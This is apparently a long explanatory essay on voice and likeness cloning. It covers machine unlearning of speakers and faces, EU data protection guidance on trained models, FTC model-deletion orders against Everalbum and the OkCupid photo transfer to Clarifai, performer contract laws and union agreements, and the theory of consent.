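| Deletes Ruth's files | Nobody can train on those copies again | The trained model and other people's copies |
| Removes her voice from the product | Customers can no longer select it | Her files, the model and clips customers have already made |
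| Retrains the model without her files | Her files have no direct influence on the new model | The ability to clone her from a new clip |
| Uses machine unlearning | Changes the existing model to reduce her influence or block her voice | Traces that the company's tests did not find |

Removing a voice from a menu, as Lovo said it had done, may only hide it from users. The company can bring it back unless it also deletes what it used to produce the voice.

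Some professional clones are easy to undo. In a system like that of Saygili and colleagues, deleting Ruth's add-on would remove everything the system had learned specifically for her clone. Removing her from a general model is much harder, because every training example affects the same numbers.

Retraining is the most reliable way to do that, but also the most expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a cheaper version, in which the developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. If Ruth's files are all in one part, only that part's model needs retraining. However, the developer has to plan for this before training, and several models each trained on a small part of the data may perform worse than one trained on all of it.

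Machine unlearning tries to produce the model that would have resulted from retraining without certain data, such as Ruth's files, while avoiding the retraining itself. Training involves some randomness, so unlearning is exact if the altered model has the same probability distribution as a model retrained without her files. A common approximate standard requires that, for any set of possible models, the two probabilities differ by at most a factor of *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 and no allowance, they can differ by about 10%. Researchers can prove such guarantees for some simple models, but for large speech and image generators they mostly rely on tests.

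### How well unlearning removes a voice or a face

Meeting this standard might not help Ruth. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to make a speech model forget particular speakers in its training data. Even a model they retrained from scratch without those speakers could imitate them closely from a short clip.

They therefore trained the model to stop copying the chosen voices. They taught it to respond to a clip of a forgotten speaker as the original model would have responded without a clip, by producing speech in a more or less random voice. The average similarity between the output and the forgotten speakers' voices fell from about 0.71 to 0.17. For other speakers it fell only from 0.65 to 0.63, so the model could still copy their voices.

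Stopping a model from imitating a narrator's voice can help her prevent a replica, but it is different from erasing her data. If the method needs recordings of each speaker it blocks, a company may have to keep or collect some of her speech even when she asks it to forget her. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) describes a method that requires no retraining. It alters the model's internal activity as it generates speech and can also block people who were never in the training data, but it still has to recognise whom to block.

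Researchers have made similar progress with faces. *SUGAR* (2025) removes up to 200 people from a generator of three-dimensional faces by making it produce a different, realistic face in place of each one. But a large picture collection contains millions of people.

Unlearning can also be reversed. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that further training an image generator on apparently unrelated pictures could bring back material it had supposedly forgotten. Developers routinely train models further, so this could happen by accident. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that text models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers stored the models' numbers less precisely, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Those percentages may not apply to speech models, but they show that a model can pass a test of forgetting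 and still contain much of the information.

Unlearning is therefore most useful while the company keeps control of the model. The company can retest the model after each update and block attempts to imitate Ruth. If anyone can download the model, users can keep the old version or train the new one on her audiobook again.

### When a model still contains personal data

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out a test for whether a model retains personal data. The opinion is advisory, and national regulators decide individual cases. Its first example of a model that cannot be anonymous is one adapted to a person's recordings to mimic their voice. A company selling Ruth's replica therefore cannot argue that her personal data disappeared in training.

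For a model not designed to reproduce anyone in its training data, the answer depends on how likely somebody is to extract personal data about those people directly from the model, and how likely somebody is to obtain such data by using the model, deliberately or not. Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

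This is a demanding standard, and the developer has to provide the evidence. The EDPB advises regulators to look at how the developer chose and filtered its data, whether it used privacy techniques in training, and how well the model resisted attempts to extract data. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the kind of attack tested. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download, because fewer people can attack it.

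If a model can clone any voice from three seconds of audio, its ability to clone Ruth's voice probably does not by itself prove that it contains her data. Her audiobook may have been in the training data, but when a customer supplies a clip of her, the information about her voice comes from that clip. The model would have produced much the same speech without training on recordings of her. The output still relates to her, and the company would be processing her personal data when it used the clip, so the GDPR would apply to that use.

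### Three scenarios for an unlawfully trained model

Suppose the software company had no lawful basis for training on Ruth's files. The EDPB describes three scenarios, which differ in who uses the model and whether it retains personal data.

| Scenario | Does the unlawful training affect later use? |
|---|---|
| The software company runs a model that still contains personal data | It may, depending on the case. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the later use, the earlier breach counts in the balance |
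| Another company runs such a model | It may, and regulators should ask whether that company properly checked how the developer had trained it |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it | Not under the GDPR, as long as running it really involves no personal data |

In the second scenario, an app maker that licenses the model should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. It can't rely on the developer's assurances alone. How thoroughly it must check depends on the risk to the people whose data was used in training. This is stricter than the treatment of the good-faith reseller in *Yin*.

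The third scenario seems to reward a developer for breaking the law and then making the model anonymous. The developer could train on recordings it had no right to use, show that nobody can extract them from the model, and keep a product that benefited from them. This is because data protection law covers information about identifiable people, and an anonymous model contains none. But Ruth objected to general training mostly because of lost work, and making the model anonymous doesn't address that.

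However, in all three scenarios, regulators can still act against the developer for the original training. The EDPB lists fines, temporary limits on processing and erasure of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, a regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. To decide that, it should consider the seriousness of the breach, the risk to people, the amount of data, the cost and whether retraining would be enough. Deleting a replica of Ruth would be easy to justify on these criteria, but deleting a general model because 0.02% of its data came from her probably would not be.

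The EDPB mentions unlearning among the voluntary measures that may help a developer show that its interests outweigh other people's. It does not treat unlearning as an automatic substitute for the developer's existing duties, such as erasing data on request.

### Purpose limitation for models

An anonymous model can still be used in ways that the people who supplied its data would never have accepted. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) regard this as a serious gap in EU law. They imagine psychiatric patients who volunteer recordings so that a university hospital can train a model to detect depression and anxiety from speech. The hospital anonymises the data and the model, then passes the model to an insurance company, which uses it on people who phone to apply for cover.

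The GDPR applies when the insurer analyses the callers' voices, but applicants may have little choice about consenting if they want insurance. The insurer could also avoid recording a diagnosis by making the psychiatric prediction a hidden step in a larger risk score. heise online's *AI models* mentions a company that already offers to identify depressed job applicants by voice.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules:

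1. Developers may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which somebody collected its training data.
2. Anyone who trains on a dataset must be able to prove what those purposes were, and both the training and the model's use must follow them.

These rules would apply even to anonymous data and models. The insurer could not use the hospital's model, or obtain the anonymous recordings to train its own. Developers of models with a high risk of harmful reuse would have to register them with a public authority.

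Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's argument is more about power than about the patients' privacy. Whoever has a trained model can make predictions about very many people who contributed nothing to it, and those people cannot easily find out or object. In their view, the existence of such a model creates a risk that grows as public control over its possible uses weakens. They think the AI Act intervenes too late because it mostly regulates particular applications, not the movement of models between them.

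One objection is that a fixed purpose would prevent the useful results that research often produces unexpectedly. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that their proposal would help research by protecting against abuse of its results. That seems right for the hospital, since patients may be more willing to volunteer if an insurer can never use the model. The answer is less convincing for a model that turns out to detect a different illness, because the first rule contains nothing like the GDPR's compatibility test. Read literally, the rule would also stop a developer from using audiobooks to improve speech recognition for deaf people.

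A deeper difficulty is that the limit depends on what the patients agreed to, while the harm falls mostly on the insurance applicants. If the insurer had instead paid volunteers to record themselves for the stated purpose of scoring insurance risks, the two rules would let it use the resulting model on applicants, who would be no better off. Banning or restricting the harmful use, whatever the source of the data, would protect applicants more directly. The AI Act already does some of this by treating AI for recruitment and for pricing health insurance as high-risk.

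The patients' purpose still matters because they helped to make the model, and they did so for medicine. On the waiver view of consent, anonymising their recordings does not turn permission for medical research into permission for insurance. A modest version of the proposal would therefore bind the organisation that made the promise and whoever receives the model from it, but allow closely related uses. The American rule that keeps generative models of genomic data within approved projects works somewhat like this.

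Enforcing such limits on general models would be much harder. The thousands of collections used to train a speech model may each have been made for a different purpose, and few will have been made to train a speech model. Once developers release the model for anyone to download, no authority can track every copy.

### Three million photographs from OkCupid

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the FTC usually relies on its power to act against companies that deceive consumers. This may achieve little once the data has gone to someone else, as the case of the dating service OkCupid shows.

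According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, the chief executive of Clarifai, an image recognition company, emailed a founder of the dating service OkCupid in September 2014 and asked for large sets of users' photographs. Clarifai had no business relationship with OkCupid, but all four of OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. Match, the company behind several other dating services, had bought OkCupid in 2011, but one founder was still president of the company that ran OkCupid, and another was chief executive of a Match company.

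OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photographs, along with users' locations and demographic information. The president and the chief technology officer were directly involved. Clarifai paid nothing and provided no service in return. OkCupid did not sign a formal agreement with Clarifai or limit how it could use the data.

OkCupid's privacy policy promised that the company would share personal information only with service providers, business partners and related companies, or when the law required it. Otherwise, it would first tell users and let them opt out. Clarifai fitted none of these categories, and OkCupid never told users about the transfer. This is an easier case than one involving an old, vaguely worded contract, because OkCupid had listed the permitted recipients itself.

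After *The New York Times* prepared a 2019 story about the photographs, OkCupid denied having helped Clarifai. The FTC alleges that OkCupid told users who asked that "any implication that OkCupid released users' information" to Clarifai was false. The investigation was slow, partly because the FTC had to go to court to get documents. In May 2022, it petitioned to make Match hand them over, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*.

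The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its Match affiliate on 30 March 2026. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars the companies from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete personal information, and requires them to report on their compliance and keep certain records. They did not admit the allegations and do not have to pay anything. The FTC described the ban as permanent, although the order expires after 20 years. Reuters reported that the settlement still needed court approval and that future violations could lead to fines.

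The FTC imposed no fine because it generally cannot do so for a first violation of the broad ban on deceptive practices. But the order also does not require anyone to notify the users or delete anything, and it does not bind Clarifai. The FTC claimed that OkCupid had broken its promise to users, and Clarifai had made them no such promise.

Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the material anyway, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), which cites a document seen by Reuters. On 16 April, it told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the photographs and had not shared the data with third parties. Trahan called this a step in the right direction but said the FTC should never have settled for less.

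The deletion came more than eleven years after the transfer. Image recognition improved greatly in that time, so models from 2014 had probably lost most of their commercial value. Clarifai has not said how long it used those models. Its statement also does not establish whether anything learned from the photographs survives in later models, as could happen if an old model labelled the pictures used to train a new one.

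### Everalbum had to delete its models

Five years earlier, the FTC had ordered Everalbum, which ran the photo storage and organising app Ever, to delete models as well as data. In February 2017, Everalbum added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them and was on by default, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021). The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would not apply face recognition unless they chose it, although most could not turn it off. Everalbum also kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, despite having promised to delete them.

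The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photographs and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the face measurements of users who had not expressly consented. In that time, it also had to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users, and confirm their destruction under penalty of perjury. The order's definition of biometric information includes voice recordings, so the same wording could apply to a speech model.

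| | Everalbum (2021) | OkCupid (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who misled the users, according to the FTC | Everalbum | OkCupid |
| Who had the models | Everalbum | Clarifai |
| Does the order require model deletion? | Yes | No |
| Payment | None | None |
| Reported result | Everalbum confirmed deletion | Clarifai confirmed deletion without an order |

The FTC orders model deletion so that companies do not profit from data they obtained by deception. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, who compared deletion to making a company give up money from a deceptively marketed product. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, another commissioner, Rohit Chopra, called deletion a "course correction" because earlier settlements had let companies keep what they had built.

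Before its settlement with Everalbum, the FTC had covered algorithms in a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. The Everalbum complaint suggested that the company had trained on improperly obtained pictures but, as the law firm Perkins Coie pointed out, did not charge it with a violation for doing so. Everalbum agreed to the order, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed it. The FTC has since used the remedy in other settlements, including with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

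Everalbum stayed in business after deleting its models. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020 and later changed its name to Paravision. In its compliance report, Paravision confirmed the deletions and said that it had not trained the face recognition technology it was selling on Ever users' data, so the deletions had apparently done it little harm by then. Its sources were public datasets, employees who had consented in writing, and suppliers whose contracts required them to obtain consent. For the suppliers' data, Paravision still relied on their assurance that the people pictured had been asked.

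### Deletion or compensation

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes two ways of protecting a right, which correspond to the two remedies of deletion and payment. Under a property rule, others need the owner's agreement, and the owner can name a price. Under a liability rule, others can go ahead without that agreement if they pay an amount set by someone else, usually a court. Deleting a model helps to restore a person's power to refuse. If the person gets only money and the company keeps the model, the company has in effect bought a licence without the person's agreement.

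Deletion suits a replica because a replica can keep causing harm while it is available, and deleting it takes nothing from other speakers. It especially suits someone like Gayanne Potter, who did not want the money. But deletion cannot recall what customers have already published or restore the work she has lost, so she may also need compensation, as Yin did.

For general training, deleting the model is usually a blunt remedy. The order against Everalbum covered models developed even partly with users' data. Under that rule, a developer could have to delete a speech model trained on 50,000 hours of recordings because of one misused audiobook, even if thousands of other contributions were lawful. Developers reasonably consider this disproportionate when the breach was an honest mistake. Deletion is easier to defend when the company deceived people or took most of its data unlawfully, because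 a small fine would be just another cost of building the model.

Compensation is more proportionate, but dividing the money by each person's share of the data would give each of them very little. A company that earned €10 million a year from a speech model and distributed a tenth of it to the people whose recordings it used, according to their hours of audio, would pay Ruth €200 a year if the model was trained on 50,000 hours and €2 if it was trained on 5 million. Neither amount would make up for losing one audiobook contract. A fixed sum per work can be much larger. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book, to settle *Bartz*. That settlement concerned pirated copies and required Anthropic to destroy those files, but not its models.

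A regulator can combine the remedies by ordering the software company to delete Ruth's files and any replica, block attempts to clone her voice, pay her for past use, and leave her recordings out of the next general model. Waiting for the next model would cost much less than retraining immediately, since developers replace their models often. But the existing model would stay on sale for months or years, and the company could carry out the order only if it had kept a record of which recordings were hers.

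## Contracts and laws that require specific consent

Deleting a model or paying for its past use comes after the damage, so performers' unions and some legislators have tried to control what people sign. They mainly target sweeping clauses, such as "for any purpose in any medium". Most of their rules require a company to describe the digital replica it wants before the performer agrees to it. Few give performers similar control over general AI training.

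### California's AB 2602

California enacted AB 2602 in September 2024, the year after a strike in which film and television actors demanded control over replicas. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Contracts against public policy* (2024), SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill, and nobody had submitted timely opposition when it reached the committee.

The law applies to contracts for a person's services. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, a clause is unenforceable if it meets all three of these conditions:

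1. It lets a company create and use a digital replica of the person's voice or likeness in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
3. Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the required way. A lawyer must have negotiated the replica licence, with clear commercial terms in a document the person signed or initialled. A union must have a collective agreement that expressly addresses replicas.

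Suppose Ruth had signed a release in California, without a lawyer or a union, for "the narrator's voice and likeness, for any purpose, in all media now known or hereafter devised". Her publisher then has a replica narrate the novel's sequel. The clause meets the first condition, because the publisher would otherwise have needed a narrator. The clause still meets it if a company sells the replica for birthday messages and argues that nobody would have hired Ruth to record them. The condition concerns what the clause allows, and "any purpose" includes narrating the sequel.

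Ruth's clause meets the second condition too. *Lights, Camera, Legislation* (Miller, Trowell and Vallens, 2025) quotes a similar sample clause that the bill's author wanted to make unenforceable. It covers a performer's "actual or simulated" voice in all media and technologies, "throughout the universe and in perpetuity". However, a company doesn't need a description for uses consistent with the contract and with the fundamental character of the original recording. So the publisher could probably still use a clone to correct a character's mispronounced name.

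The third condition is the biggest gap in the law. If a lawyer had negotiated the replica licence for Ruth and she had initialled its clearly stated commercial terms, the clause could be enforceable however vaguely it described the uses. A lawyer can understand a bad clause and still fail to get it removed, so the assumption behind the condition, that represented performers can look after themselves, is unreliable.

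Ruth would not receive money just because the clause was unenforceable. She would need another claim, such as one under California's right of publicity, and the publisher could no longer use the clause as a defense. The rest of her contract would survive, including any promise of exclusivity, so she might stop the publisher from using a replica of her and still be unable to sell one to a competitor.

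AB 2602 does not cover general training. As introduced in February 2024, the bill (California Legislature, *Contracts against public policy*, 2024) would also have covered clauses that let a company use someone's voice and likeness to train a generative AI system. It would have applied retroactively and required companies to tell people by February 2025 that such clauses were unenforceable. Legislators had removed these provisions by June 2024.

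### New York's version

In December 2024, New York enacted a law that Miller and colleagues call substantially identical to California's. They say California's law can apply to a contract from any year if the replica's performance dates from 2025 or later, but New York's covers only contracts signed or modified from 1 January 2025. If Ruth had signed her release in 1990, only California's law would help her.

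California and New York also define a replica differently. California's law requires a highly realistic imitation that is "readily identifiable" as the person. Under the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025), a layperson must be unable to readily distinguish the imitation from the real voice or likeness. If a clone of Ruth's voice had a slight metallic edge, listeners might recognise her but also notice that the voice was synthetic, so the clone could fall under California's law but probably not New York's.

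New York's law also has a misplaced "not" in its condition about lawyers, so a literal reading could void a clause when the performer had a lawyer and the terms were clear. A court would presumably read the condition as legislators intended. Like California's law, New York's doesn't mention training.

### The film and television agreements

Collective agreements can do more than these laws because they also set pay and continuing duties. The table compares three that SAG-AFTRA negotiated.

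| Agreement | Digital replicas | General training | Consent during a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and television, 2023 | Consent to a described use, with separate consent for other projects | No consent needed, only talks about possible payment | No rule suspending it |
| Video games, 2025 | Similar consent, pay by the line and a report on use | No consent needed if the output is not identifiable as the performer | Suspended, except for replicas already built into a game for live dialogue |
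| Film and television, 2026 | The 2023 rules, with additions | Notice to the union of some licences, and talks on request | Producers may not use a replica if its use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |

Under SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA*, a producer normally has to give an actor 48 hours' notice of a session to create a replica. The actor must consent in a separately signed or initialled statement, and using the replica for new material requires a reasonably specific description of that use. If the producer uses the replica for scenes the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the producer generally pays for the days the actor would have worked.

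Producers may not obtain consent for other films when they hire an actor, except for identified projects such as a trilogy. This is stricter than AB 2602, which lets a company ask on the first day for consent to every use it describes. But consent for the film itself can still be part of the employment contract.

The 2023 agreement has weak remedies. Performers can take violations to arbitration, but the arbitrator can award only money. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, performers have something like a property right when a producer asks for consent, because they can refuse, but only the protection of a liability rule once a producer has gone ahead without it.

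The successor agreement runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Members approved it with 91.42% of the vote on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) summarises the changes, which close several gaps.

 

For films that start shooting from July 2027, producers need consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language. Producers that transfer a replica to another company also remain responsible for the replica rules unless the union approves the new owner and that owner accepts the rules in writing. This addresses the problem in *Yin*, where the recording passed to companies that had no contract with the actor.

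The Association of Talent Agents describes a much weaker rule for general training. If an unaffiliated company pays a producer for a licence to train a commercially available, public-facing AI system on performances, the producer must notify the union. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to performers. Neither the union nor the performer can veto the licence, and the rule doesn't seem to cover a studio that trains its own private model.

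TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026) reports that the strike rule is new. The rule stops a studio from using an actor's earlier consent to keep filming with her replica while she is on strike. But RedShark News (2026) points out that the union cannot strike over AI until 2030, a long time given how quickly the technology is changing.

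### Video games and commercials

SAG-AFTRA's video game agreement followed a strike that lasted nearly a year. A performer receives a session fee for every 300 lines her vocal replica generates, with a line averaging about ten words, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025). The agreement does not cover audiobooks, but at that rate a replica reading Ruth's novel, at roughly 90,000 words, would earn her about 30 session fees. Owing those fees, a publisher would save much less by replacing her.

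Within 90 days of a game's release, employers must also report how they used a replica, as Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains. Performers can't easily check that use, because a large game may contain hundreds of hours of play.

These rules depend on whether the result is "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) infers that a new performance is exempt if nobody could identify the performer in it, even if a company used that performer's work to make it. A game company also doesn't need fresh consent for a replica if it comes from another business that the performer has authorised. If Ruth had licensed her voice to an online voice marketplace, a replica of her voice could therefore appear in a game she had never heard of.

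The union and the employers disagreed about how a strike should affect consent. In its *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025), SAG-AFTRA objected that the employers' wording would make performers repay part of their fee before suspending consent. The union proposed suspending consent automatically for games affected by a strike and by written notice for other games. The final agreement suspends consent in a strike, but Slator reports that performers cannot revoke it for a replica already built into a game to generate dialogue as people play. Employers have a practical reason for this exception, since removing the replica could break a game that customers have bought.

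SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contracts for commercials require advertisers to get performers' consent before training AI on their data or creating any replica of them. Each time advertisers use a replica to generate a performance, they owe 1.5 times the session fee plus the usual fees for holding and using the commercial, according to SAG-AFTRA. Members approved the contracts by 96.90% to 3.10% (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

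The commercials contracts show that a whole industry can agree to ask for consent before AI training. Film studios may have resisted such a rule because they own large archives they could license to AI companies.

### Equity and the scanning ballot

In Britain, where performers have no general right in their voice or likeness, Equity has tried to get protection through bargaining. In December 2025 it asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. More than 99% of voters said yes, on a turnout of about 75%. The ballot was only indicative, so a member who refused a scan would not have had the legal protection of an official strike. But it showed producers that refusals might be widespread.

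In November 2026 the union Equity announced terms with Pact, the trade body for independent producers. C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026) reports that Equity called them the first collective AI protections in British film and television. Both that report and Creamer's *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (2026) describe the protections as secured, but members still had to vote on the terms. Nearly 8,000 were eligible, and the ballot was due to close on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). The three-year offer combines rules on replicas with higher pay, including a 24.1% rise in specified minimum fees for films with budgets above £50 million.

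In Wales, members voted for a separate agreement covering programmes for the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. Its terms include AI as well as pay, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*. Neither agreement would have covered Gayanne Potter's work for a software company.

### German voice actors and Netflix

At the start of 2026, Netflix introduced contract terms for German dubbing that specifically allowed it to use recordings to train AI. The Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen (VDS), an association of voice actors, complained that the terms did not provide separate payment for this, and many actors refused to work on Netflix productions. Reuters reported in January that Netflix had offered to meet the association but warned that it might have to release programmes with German subtitles instead of dubbing.

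The German purpose rule gives companies a reason to name the rights they want, and Netflix named AI training in its contract. The actors understood the clause well enough to boycott it. Requiring specific wording doesn't resolve their complaint, which was that they had to accept the clause to get the work.

Netflix can argue that a company may choose its hiring terms and that the actors were free to decline. But dubbing actors depend on a few large customers, which gave Netflix some bargaining power. The actors had some too, because viewers who are used to one actor's voice for a Hollywood star may notice a replacement. An individual narrator facing a large publisher usually lacks such power.

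### Actors who agreed to become avatars

Some actors have knowingly sold the right to synthesise them. Synthesia, a London company, films actors and turns them into avatars, which are on-screen presenters that read out scripts its customers type. Businesses mostly use these avatars for training videos and presentations.

In early 2023 Synthesia's avatars appeared as newsreaders in videos praising Venezuela's economy and in "Wolf News", part of a pro-Chinese campaign that the research company Graphika exposed. Other avatars urged viewers to support Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso.

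In October 2024, *The Guardian* identified two of the people whose likenesses were used for the Burkina Faso avatars. One was Connor Yeates, a model and comedian who was sleeping on a friend's couch when his agent called in 2022. Synthesia offered him almost £4,000 for a day's filming and three years' use of his image. The other, Mark Torres, feared that people would think he was involved in the coup. Neither man knew about the videos until the newspaper contacted him, more than a year after they appeared.

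Other companies' contracts have caused similar trouble. In 2025 the news agency AFP interviewed Adam Coy, a New York actor who had licensed his face and voice to a company called MCM for a year for $1,000. His partner's mother found videos in which his avatar claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters. His contract ruled out pornography and the promotion of alcohol and tobacco, but it did not rule out videos like these. Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, found his avatar posing as a doctor and advertising dubious cures on social media. He wanted the videos removed, but his contract did not give him the right to have them taken down.

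All three actors had agreed to a replica, and Yeates and Coy had also agreed to a fee and a time limit. Coy's list of banned subjects was too short, and Lee had no way to enforce any limit. In Yeates's case, the company failed to stop customers from producing propaganda. A more specific contract could have helped Coy and Lee, but Yeates mainly needed somebody to check the scripts.

Synthesia said it had banned the accounts responsible in 2023, hired more moderators and improved its automatic checks. It also restricted news-style videos to corporate customers. In 2025 it set aside company shares for some of its actors. The shares give them a stake in the avatars' success but do not let them veto scripts.

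These cases became known because journalists investigated them, so they can't be used to estimate how often customers misuse avatars. Most corporate training videos probably don't embarrass the actors whose avatars appear in them. But an actor can't judge the risk of embarrassment when signing, because it depends on who the company's future customers are and how carefully the company will check their scripts.

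### Consent as a condition of work

Yeates told *The Guardian* that he didn't have rich parents and needed the money. If performers accept a replica clause mainly because they can't afford to lose the job, their signatures may be weak evidence that they want a replica. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the same worry led SAG-AFTRA to oppose the studios' original proposal to obtain consent at "initial employment". Equity (2026) also described its members as a precarious workforce when it published a survey that found strong support for AI protections.

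Needing money does not by itself make consent invalid, because most people work for money. If the law refused to recognise such consent, performers who wanted to sell a replica would lose that income. The objection is stronger when a company makes a replica a condition of a job that can be done without one. Ruth's publisher, for example, can record a novel without cloning her, whereas Synthesia could not have hired Yeates without making an avatar.

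In "Murky Consent" (2024), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that the law should stop treating consent as either present or absent. People agree to the use of their personal data without reading the terms, understanding the risks or having much choice. He doubts that longer notices and more checkboxes can fix this. But a law that treated all such consent as worthless would stop people from agreeing to things they want.

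Solove therefore proposes treating most consent of this kind as "murky", giving a company only a weak, limited permission. The company would have to ask in an appropriate way, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. Under these duties, Yeates's signature would let Synthesia make his avatar, but he would not have to predict every bad script, and the company could not defend the propaganda by pointing to a broad clause.

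Developers can object that they would never know exactly what they had bought, because a court might later decide that a use went against the performer's expectations, even if both sides had discussed it. That risk would also lower what companies would pay for a replica. The objection is fair for negotiated contracts, but Solove is mainly concerned with privacy notices that people click through. A consent that a performer discusses with an agent and signs separately is much less murky, and courts could reasonably give it more weight.

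Collective bargaining partly addresses the problem of whether consent is voluntary. A performer who asks a studio to remove a clause may lose the role, but a union can refuse the clause on behalf of everyone the studio might hire instead. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues more generally that workers need "countervailing power" as employers adopt AI. The ban on obtaining consent at the hiring stage for other films is a good example, because few actors could have negotiated it alone.

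But a union's agreement also binds members who did not consent to it. Fewer than one in five SAG-AFTRA members voted on the 2026 agreement, and it applies even to those who opposed it. The agreement still leaves an actor to decide whether to accept a replica in the film that is hiring her, and she may lose the job if she refuses. Many voice actors also sell recordings as freelancers, as Lehrman and Sage did on Fiverr, and American competition law can prevent independent contractors from jointly setting their prices.

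### Harm to performers who refuse

Even fully voluntary consent can hurt other people. Suppose ten narrators each earn €30,000 a year from one publisher. The publisher offers €40,000 for a permanent voice replica and needs only one. If nobody accepts, all ten keep their work. But a narrator who expects somebody else to accept also expects to lose her work, so she may as well take the €40,000 herself. Even if every narrator chooses sensibly, nine can lose their work from this publisher and receive no payment for a replica.

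On the waiver view, the narrator who sells has not wronged the other nine. She gave up a claim over her own voice, and the others never had a right to the publisher's business. A human narrator who works for half the usual fee can also harm competitors. Listeners may benefit too, if replicas make it affordable to record books that nobody would otherwise narrate.

The harm doesn't invalidate the seller's consent, but it is a reason for rules that offer protection individual consent cannot. Minimum pay for replicas is probably the most useful of these rules, since it reduces how much producers save by replacing people. The strike rules also protect others, because without them a studio could use one actor's earlier consent to weaken a strike by everyone else. Under the 2026 film agreement, producers have to show that a wholly synthetic performer in a human role adds "significant additional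 value" even compared with a replica of a real actor.

General training has a similar effect on people who refuse. A model trained on other people's voices can still clone Ruth's, so only limits on its output can protect her from a replica.

### A procedure for developers

A developer can combine these rules into five steps.

| Step | Main cost | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Record the original purpose | Little for new recordings, but staff time to trace old contracts | A later team or buyer does not know that a limit exists |
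| Check who gave permission | Legal review, and some recordings the developer cannot use | The developer relies on a copyright owner to permit use of somebody else's voice, as in *Yin* |
| Ask separately about training and replicas | A second question, a replica fee and some refusals | A person who accepts general training unknowingly sells a replica too |
| Limit outputs and duration | Moderators, lost customers and renewal fees | Customers put propaganda or false medical claims in an actor's mouth |
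| Ask again when the use changes | Up-to-date contact details, delay and more refusals | Recordings made for research end up in a commercial product, as Lehrman alleges |

The record of purpose should stay attached to each file and include the exact wording the person saw, because the next company can't tell from a summary such as "consented" what the person agreed to. The second step is to compare that wording with the planned use. For a general model, a copyright licence and a suitable basis in data protection law may be enough. For a voice replica, the developer should have permission from the person whose voice it is, or from someone that person clearly authorised to give it.

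When asking for consent to make a replica, the developer should name the product, the kinds of customer, the banned subjects, the fee and the end date. It should let people refuse the replica and still do the original job, unless the job is to make one. The developer gives up some bargaining power this way, but the consent becomes much better evidence of what the person wants.

People have to enforce limits on output. A replica service could automatically block scripts about elections or medical treatment and have moderators review doubtful ones. It could also send each actor a regular report, as game companies must. Yeates might then have learned of the Burkina Faso videos within weeks. When the agreed term ends, the company can delete the replica. A general model has no comparable end date, and the developer should say so before asking for consent to training.

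Developers should ask for consent again for each new product, recipient or ability. For example, if a company trained a model on Ruth's recordings to transcribe speech and now wants it to speak, her earlier answer doesn't settle whether she agrees to the new use. If she doesn't reply, the company should not treat that as agreement to a replica of her voice.

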